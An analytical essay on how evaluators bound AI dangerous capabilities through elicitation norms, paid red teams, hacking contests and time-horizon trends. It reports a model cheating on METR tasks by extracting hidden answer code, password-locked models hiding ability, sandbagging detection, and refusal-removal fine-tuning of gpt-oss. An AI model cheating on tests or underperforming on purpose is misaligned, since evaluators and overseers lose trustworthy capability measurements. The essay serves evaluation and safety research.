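METR also obtained OpenAI's assurance that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. In the 2024 guidelines the evaluators vouch for the elicitation, but it makes sense for the developer to do so here because only the developer knows its unpublished methods. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements, so this part of its conclusion rests on OpenAI's word.

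More recently, METR has had more trouble interpreting successes than failures. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual refusals, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

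A standard for evaluators' effort therefore also needs a rule for doubtful successes. METR worried that evaluators could game a test by dismissing successes as spurious, so in its 2024 guidelines it recommended changing and rerunning a task only if the code had a clear bug or a new trial with people showed that the task had become easier.

METR has since shifted some of its attention from single models to whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned AI than testing one model at its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers the incidents inside a company, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An elicitation score can inform such an assessment, but the assessment doesn't have to rely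 on it alone.

Other bodies still use the 2024 material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agent tests out of its July 2026 guidance and referred readers to several other documents, including METR's example protocol, which is based on METR's own guidelines.

### The EU code and the British protocol

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets two kinds of standard for companies that sign it. Their elicitation techniques must be at least state of the art. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffold its ordinary users are likely to have. The duty to match ordinary users' tools would have caught the ARC-AGI-3 problem, since OpenAI already offered the better memory settings to its customers.

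The code applies to the most advanced models, those that the EU's AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Act's obligations for these models took effect on 2 August 2025.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is more specific about resources. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing for long runs and repeats. They should also have engineers to fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. METR would class these as spurious failures. The code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests, and companies must also give outside evaluators adequate time. METR had ten business days for Mythos 5.1 and six days for o1-preview.

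The elicitation rule is vague. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology that "goes beyond best practice", which is still open to dispute, and the rule doesn't specify how a company should measure an attacker's skill at elicitation. But the same glossary describes one type of outside attacker on a company as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Regulators could adopt that description, almost unchanged, as an effort norm for hacking tests.

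AISI, the British institute, wrote its protocol for its own staff. The protocol includes a checklist that tells them to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. A reviewer can easily check for a baseline, but nobody can try every possible prompt, so a reviewer can check the last item only if the staff write down which techniques they mean. AISI also considers how attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. It treats the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms" and has a working group to coordinate them. This is more realistic than a rigid checklist, though it gives outsiders fewer fixed standards to hold the institute to.

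The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for a similar record of every setting evaluators tried, what they discarded and why. It also suggests splitting the test material into a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final evaluation. It intended this split for tests with many questions. An agent suite of 20 tasks would leave only four to six for the final score, so evaluators would need more tasks or a different suite for tuning.

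### What companies promise and what they report

By late 2025, few AI companies had published anything close to their own standard for how hard evaluators must try. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies for the research group SaferAI. One criterion was whether a company's elicitation methods were comprehensive enough to match likely attackers. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several strategies in some depth. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers but gave no numbers. Five of the 12 companies scored zero.

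These grades measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ, so OpenAI's 90% does not mean that its tests come within 10% of what an attacker could achieve. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its evaluation methods, so readers mostly have to trust that the companies follow their own policies. California law may encourage vague commitments, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise only to elicit "as appropriate".

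In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers' test reports with the EU's elicitation rule. It found elicitation methods in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none in those from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done some elicitation without reporting it, but an outsider can't count a low score under any norm unless the developer says how it got the score. Even OpenAI did not specify which of its tests had used custom training, scaffolds or special prompts.

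### Where effort norms fail

Evaluators can comply with a norm without trying very hard, for example by running a minimal amount of training and spending 20 business days on a poor scaffold. A norm usually specifies inputs such as time, tokens and techniques, but evaluators cannot work out the miss rate from these. Measuring it requires a trial on a reference model, which Kaur calls a positive control. METR recommended something similar in 2024, with GPT-4 as the reference model. It also suggested trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide its full ability until it sees a password. Good elicitation should recover the ability without the password. METR did not make this test compulsory, but a norm that required it would be much harder to satisfy with little effort.

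Fixed procedures also go out of date. When METR wrote its guidelines, it proposed training GPT-4 to recognise spurious failures, and few models at the time could use the token budgets that AISI now finds necessary. *Frontier Lag* describes a related "publication elicitation gap" in academic research, which slow publication and limited access to models can widen. Requiring evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods avoids relying on an outdated list but makes compliance harder to judge. A reasonable compromise is to name the required methods at the start of each evaluation and revise the list on a schedule. Old results also need revisiting, because new methods can make an old model more capable. Microsoft had committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months for this reason, but seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less on how their assessments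 account for improvements after training.

Once a model is public, its users will collectively try far more things than any evaluator could. Suppose a certain trick unlocks a dangerous ability, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A team that makes 500 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of success. If users make 100,000 such attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Skill can largely make up for having fewer attempts. If each of the team's attempts were 100 times as likely to work, the team would find the trick more than 99% of the time. But evaluators cannot count on being that much better than everyone else, and users share what they find.

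Norms that match the effort of a single attacker can require too little effort, since a data analyst with $1,000 can copy a trick that took strangers months to discover. The evaluators' closing declaration should therefore lapse when someone publishes a substantially better method, and they should then repeat the test. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can add safeguards when the new score is worse. Once an open-weight model is released, it is too late to add them, so evaluators have to do more of the work beforehand.

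## Paid attempts to prove a low score wrong

Evaluators can fully meet an effort norm without caring whether the score goes up. If they work for the developer, they may even hope that it doesn't. A red-team budget addresses this if it pays people more when they succeed in overturning the low score. If skilled people with plenty of resources and a good reason to succeed still fail, the low score becomes more believable.

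A low score is more believable if a paid team tries and fails to raise it, but how much more depends on the team's resources. The budget therefore has to specify working hours, computing, the team's skills, its access to the model and its pay. A developer might, for instance, hire four hacking specialists for two months, give them $200,000 of computing and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and offer them $300,000 on top of their salaries if they get the model above the pass mark. Leaving out one item can make the others less useful. If the same specialists had only the ordinary public version, they might spend most of the two months getting around refusals.

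*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a team can only send queries and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access is complete and lets the team train the model further. Someone who misuses a company's online service has only black-box access, so if a team with white-box access fails to prove a low score wrong, that is fairly reassuring. An attacker using an open-weight model has white-box access too, so a black-box team's failure means little.

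### A stand-in for the attacker

A developer can't ask real terrorists to test its model. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer describes the red team as a substitute for them, made up of people who are at least as good at getting dangerous results out of the model. If the red team fails, the real attackers should fail too.

Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. He argues that they outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who are likely to try, and that each contractor is probably more skilled. Judging the red team then means comparing its labour and skills with the terrorists'. People can disagree about that comparison, but they can at least look at the contractors' experience and hours.

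The contractors cannot match everyone who works on open-source AI. Clymer thinks they can still keep up with lone wolves, because both can read the same published research. But a terrorist can use a method published a year after the contractors finish, so Clymer applies the comparison only to a fixed model in fixed conditions. He suggests that developers forecast improvements or repeat the evaluation as methods advance. This works only if the model stays on the developer's own servers. For an open-weight model, the developer would need a stand-in for the whole research community, and Clymer doubts that it could find one.

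### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training system. They removed nearly all of the model's refusals and trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

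The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point, and did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold beneath "Critical" in its safety policy.

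The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. It scored zero on five simulated networks unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching source code in private might accept that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

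According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

The biology comparison with o3 is useful evidence. The zeros on the simulated networks are less informative, because o3 also scored zero there without hints, so OpenAI had no model that could show the test was passable. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all five networks, but they had no human baseline. The hacking failures also leave room for doubt, because the model wasted time on slow commands, gave up early and guessed answers. METR's 2024 guidelines would probably class some of these failures as spurious. Wallace and colleagues answer that gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, so more training on hacking was unlikely to fix these habits. But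 they list their simple scaffolds and small training sets among the reasons they might not have reached the model's best performance. A doubter with enough money could try improving both, since the model is free to download.

OpenAI had a large budget, but it employed the red team and wanted to release the model. It asked METR and others to review the work rather than repeat it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment.

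METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders know that the attack fell short of the threshold but not what the threshold was.

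### Palisade's hacking contests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in the hands of attackers, instead ran two contests open to anyone in March 2025, to see whether a crowd would do better than one team. Its staff had seen how much a single team could miss. On one set of hacking challenges, earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with the model GPT-4o, and Palisade raised that to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe the contests in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

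In the first contest, 403 teams registered to attempt 20 challenges over 48 hours, with $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. Palisade had set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half, judging by how one of its own agents did on similar tasks. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20, and the best of them came 20th overall. Palisade's in-house estimate had been much too low. (Part of the error was in the difficulty, because the agent it had used for the estimate solved 14.)

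The hours spent building the agents made surprisingly little difference. CAI, the highest-ranked agent, took about 500 hours to build, while one person spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Both agents solved 19 challenges, as did an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code that Palisade had only prompted for this kind of task. With only 20 challenges, however, the contest was too easy to show what else the 500 hours might have achieved.

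The second contest, a week later, was much harder, with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. CAI again did best among the AI agents, solving 20 challenges and finishing 859th. But only two AI teams took part, and *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent's developers stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. The contest ran for several more days. The size of the competition therefore doesn't make the 42 challenges CAI left unsolved strong null results.

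An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless the organiser knows who tried and for how long. The organiser also can't count on the right people entering. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking and none took part, although CAI's makers entered uninvited.

CAI's makers later won a larger prize, $50,000, at a capture-the-flag contest where their agent found 41 of the 45 flags. Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (2025) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that well-built agents have made this type of contest a solved game. A contest now would need harder targets. Irregular's Elite challenges might be hard enough, since neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of them.

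### How much several teams add

Suppose that some improvement would take a model over the pass mark, and that each team has a 30% chance of finding it. If *n* teams work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7ⁿ, which is 17% for five teams and 3% for ten. An organiser who wants this chance below 5% needs at least nine teams. These figures assume that the improvement exists, so they are not probabilities that the model is dangerous.

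Teams are rarely independent, though. They read the same papers and often start from the same software. Suppose that half the time, the improvement lies somewhere that none of them would look, and that otherwise each team has a 0.6 chance of finding it. Each team's overall chance is still 0.3, but extra teams now help much less:

| Teams | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
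|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

With the blind spot, doubling the number of teams from five to ten lowers the miss rate by only half a percentage point.

This happened to Palisade in its second contest. It entered three agents of its own, which solved five, three and two of the 62 challenges. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Failures on those challenges were not evidence about the models' abilities, even when all three agents failed. The fault doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the best agent solved at most a quarter of the roughly 20 other challenges.

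An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds and tools and keeping them apart at first. Once each team has run out of ideas, the teams can pool their findings, in case two partial improvements work better together.

### What the reward has to be

Palisade's prizes were small, but a contest to overturn a null result on a dangerous ability would probably cost much more. Suppose an attempt costs each team $50,000, and the first of five independent teams to find an improvement that overturns the result takes the whole prize. If such an improvement certainly exists, each team has about a one-in-six chance of winning, so the prize has to be about $300,000 for the teams to break even. If the teams think there is only a 20% chance that it exists, the prize has to be about $1.5 million.

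A fixed prize attracts the least effort when people expect the low score to hold, and the lack of attempts will then look like confirmation. Paying all five teams for their time would cost $250,000, the same as the organiser's average payout with the $1.5 million prize, and would ensure that somebody does the work. A salary with a smaller bonus for success is probably the better design.

CAI's makers can hardly have spent 500 hours just for a share of $7,500, so they presumably had other motives, such as publicity. But someone who finds out how to make a model help with a biological weapon can't publicize it on a leaderboard.

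OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This is a sensible safeguard against paying for favorable findings, but it also rules out a bonus for proving a low score wrong. An independent body could hold the bonus and decide when to pay it. It would need to verify claimed successes carefully, because a team with $300,000 at stake has a reason to exaggerate.

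### Who chooses the team, and who lets it in

A developer that hires several teams to try to raise a low score, and chooses which reports to publish, can nearly always find one from a team that failed. If five independent teams each have a 0.3 chance of finding an improvement that exists, at least one will miss it 99.8% of the time. Readers who see only that team's report will think the low score held up under a serious test. To prevent this, the developer could register every team it hires before the work begins.

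OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. METR wrote its review of the gpt-oss study under such an agreement. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a bad result, but readers have to trust both organisations on that.

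Developers also decide how much time outside evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that longer and deeper access would let evaluators find more hidden abilities. Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator given a model that doesn't refuse requests could leak secrets or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and precautions from other industries can probably manage these risks.

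Even a government institute can lose its access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners.

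The restriction did not last. On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep testing models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident that this would include the latest models, but said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December paper on the Zero Energy tests, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), shows that the institute could still test OpenAI's models without their cyber safeguards.

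Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and point out that AISI relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. If a developer can exclude the red team most likely to succeed, the failure of the teams it does admit is less convincing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for verification outside the companies. But an outside team is not fully independent if it depends on the developer for its next contract.

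### When someone calls the budget too small

Critics of discounting can object that an evaluator who dislikes the outcome of a paid attempt can always say the budget was too small, just as they could always blame the original low score on poor elicitation.

When an evaluator still doubts a low score after a paid attempt to raise it has failed, the best reply is to ask what budget would have been enough. If they answer "eight specialists, six months and $2 million of computing", somebody can fund that attempt and see whether the score rises. If they say no budget would be enough, they have admitted that no failed attempt could change their mind, and other people can stop treating their doubt as a finding about this model.

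Sometimes the objector will name a sum that no one is willing to pay. That can be fair, for instance if the worry is a hostile government, but the sum is arbitrary unless the objector says which attacker it represents.

Spending more money also does not always help resolve a doubtful result. If the teams are independent, adding a sixth would lower the miss rate from 17% to 12%, but adding an eleventh would lower it by less than one percentage point. If the teams share a blind spot, the objector should ask for a different kind of team instead. Citing the biology start-up that OpenAI left out of METR's review is a good example of a specific objection, because it identifies who might do better than OpenAI's staff and how.

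The objector should name the budget before the attempt starts. If they raise it afterwards only because the red team failed, they are no longer using the attempt as a test.

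## Bounds drawn from capability trends

When a paid red team fails to raise a low score, a skeptic can still argue that a bigger budget could have raised it. Evaluators can use capability trends to put a bound on how much higher the score could plausibly have gone. AI systems have improved fairly steadily on some measures, so evaluators can estimate from earlier models' results how capable a new model could be.

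The evaluator fits a line to the earlier results and uses it to predict the new model's score. They take the higher of the predicted and measured scores, add a safety margin for better elicitation, and compare the total with the capability threshold. This requires a scale that works for both weak and strong models.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced the best-known scale of this kind, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Human working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

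METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

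GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR published new estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

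The longest time horizon estimates are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks. Cheating also matters more on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

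The horizon is also an average over many tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a ten-hour horizon may reliably do some tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the dangerous task could be among them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model has a measured horizon of 10 hours, the capability threshold is 160 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Going from 10 to 160 takes four doublings, so the developer has 16 months before its new models reach the threshold. If weak elicitation hid a factor of four, the model's real horizon is 40 hours. Only two doublings are left, which take eight months. In general:

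Months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ (measured horizon × hidden factor))

| Factor hidden by weak elicitation | Months left, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the months until future models reach the threshold. The existing model doesn't improve with the trend by itself. With the hidden factor of four included, it is at 40 hours, a quarter of the threshold.

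This is a fairly good answer to the unfalsifiability objection, because an evaluator who discounts the score has to say by how much. Anyone who thinks the model may already be at the threshold has to believe that elicitation understated the model's capability by a factor of 16, and others can ask for evidence of a gap that large.

The method also helps when a score is suspiciously low. Suppose the developer's next model comes out four months later and scores only five hours, although the trend predicts 20. The evaluator can use the 20 hours, multiply by four for elicitation, and get 80 hours, which is still half the threshold. In Redwood Research's post on elicitation, Clymer suggests that a sudden drop below the trend could indicate sandbagging, since it might be hard for a model to underperform by just enough to stay on a smooth curve. He adds that many abilities may develop too unpredictably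 for a drop to mean much.

The threshold has to specify a success rate as well as a task length. According to Metavert, METR's estimates for leading models were 16 hours or more at 50% reliability and three to four hours at 80%, a gap of at least fourfold. METR's curve is symmetrical when task length is on a logarithmic scale, so the task length at which a model succeeds about one time in five should be at least four times its 50% horizon. For an attacker who can keep trying, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours may be as useful as one with a 40-hour horizon would be to someone who needs it to work half the time.

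### How large the margin should be

Research on elicitation after training gives only a rough idea of the right margin. AISI estimates that such techniques can be worth five to twenty times as much training computation, but this doesn't convert directly into hours. If ten times the computation doubled a model's horizon, the techniques would multiply the horizon by about 1.6 to 2.5. If it quadrupled the horizon, they would multiply it by about 2.6 to 6. In its 2024 example protocol, METR suggested running experiments to measure how the horizon grows with training computation and with elicitation effort. The results would show which conversion is closer.

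Direct measurements give a similar range. METR doubted that a specialised version of GPT-5 would more than double its horizon, while AISI saw six- and sevenfold rises on hacking tasks when it allowed 20 times as many tokens. AISI deliberately started from a low token cap. METR's scores come from larger budgets, so they probably need a smaller margin for extra tokens. But gains from separate improvements can multiply. A sevenfold gain from tokens and a twofold gain from a better scaffold would combine to a factor of 14, close to the 16 in the example.

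Any margin depends on the budget an attacker might use. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that success on The Last Ones was still rising with more computing, even for the best models.

Evaluators should also be careful about applying a margin measured on weaker models to stronger ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, but that difficulty rose steadily with length above that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a new scaffold raised an old model's horizon from 5 to 20 minutes, that is weak evidence that it could raise a newer model's from 10 to 40 hours.

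A bound drawn from the trend needs a separate allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months at four months per doubling.

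### Trends in evaluations and risk reports

Under METR's 2024 protocol, an evaluator would measure a model's horizon, adjust it for further training and elicitation, and compare the result with thresholds based on an acceptable level of risk. METR was willing to defend only one very conservative bound: a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training computation. GPT-5's horizon was past one hour by August 2025, so that bound no longer helps with the leading models, though it may still be useful for small ones.

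METR similarly looked ahead when it evaluated GPT-5, assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control from that model "or near-future models" (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). It had other evidence that the scores were not misleading, including OpenAI's answers to a checklist and an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Cheating made the measured horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable, so METR relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

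OpenAI reasoned more directly from failures. In its GPT-5.6 system card, it placed the models below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, explaining that they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets (OpenAI, 2026). That judgment was about those models, and OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. Anyone who had used the GPT-5.6 result to plan for the following year would have been badly wrong.

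By late 2026 METR was also studying whether the trend had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the four-month doubling time in the example predates a twofold speed-up, the developer would have eight months left instead of 16, or four if elicitation also understated capabilities by a factor of four.

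METR's public horizon trend has not sped up nearly as much. Metavert gives METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days (4.2 months), compared with 3.6 months now. The assessment of Anthropic covers one company and uses a different index of ability, so both estimates can be right. A cautious evaluator would calculate the bound with each and use the earlier date. Outsiders cannot properly check the faster estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

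### Why the bound needs an expiry date

For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Clymer proposes treating conditions as fixed for a while, then testing again as scaffolds and training methods improve. The safety margin shows roughly how long the developer can wait between tests. If new methods double an existing model's capabilities every eight months, a fourfold margin lasts 16 months, after which the old score no longer supports the bound.

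For future models, the date also has to leave time to act. In the example with a hidden factor of four, the trend reaches the threshold in eight months. If retesting takes one month and building better safeguards takes three, the developer has to start retesting within four months.

The retest may bring the date forward. Suppose the developer expects a measured horizon of 20 hours after four months but finds 30. The horizon has tripled, so it is doubling about every 2.5 months. With the same factor of four for elicitation, the real horizon may be 120 hours, and at that rate it would reach 160 hours in about one month instead of four.

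A bound should also expire early if the tests become too easy. When METR's suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, an evaluator with a 160-hour threshold would have had to assume that the trend continued through a further tenfold increase, which nobody could check. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a horizon with an existing suite. Building harder tasks takes longer, and AISI needed five months to build its hardest range.

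### How Zero Energy went from no solutions to all of them

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs. Constantin reported that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

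Before GPT-6 Astra, a trend fitted to success rates on Zero Energy would have been a flat line at zero, and an evaluator who extended it would have predicted more failures. Such a trend can mislead even when the underlying ability improves smoothly, because small gains in reliability multiply over the many steps of a task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that there is no scale of AI ability on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement.

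On Irregular's challenges, which vary in difficulty, the change between the same two models was less abrupt, from 15% solved to 38%. That is still a large jump, but the earlier score was above zero, so an evaluator could have included it in a trend.

Time and cost can still show improvement after a range has become too easy for success rates to show it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in 100% of attempts, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours and the median cost from $429 to $168.

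AISI noted that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that the network had no active defenders, and that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The models might do worse against a real company. These limits matter less when comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, provided both faced the same conditions.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026 on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought the forecast was much too conservative (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities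 (again)*). The figure for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is roughly 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range.

AISI also had to revise its trend for AI hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for its own measure of the cyber time horizon. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon beat that projection too. With AISI's figures, the revision would cut the time left in the worked example from 32 months to under 19.

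Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, better models will speed up progress further, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late.

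There is also evidence that the trends exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so an evaluator relying on the benchmark trend might predict that a model will reach a threshold 20 months before it actually does.

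This matters more for predicting when AI will replace researchers than for bounding hacking ability. Much research has no clear test of success, whereas hacking, like many benchmarks, usually gives feedback on whether an attempt has worked. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Evaluators should therefore fit the trend to tasks that resemble the threat they are worried about.

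### Errors shared by all the earlier scores

A trend can correct for unusually poor elicitation of one model, but not for a weakness that the earlier tests shared. If evaluators measured every model at half its real horizon, the doubling time would still be right, but each model would be one doubling further along than the trend showed. In the worked example, the developer would have four months less than the trend predicted, and a safety margin of two would cover the difference.

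A bound drawn from the trend is worse if elicitation has fallen further behind as models have improved. Suppose models' real horizons double every three months, growing 16-fold in a year, while the factor by which weak elicitation understates them grows from one to four. The measured horizons then grow only fourfold, and the evaluator concludes that models' horizons double every six months.

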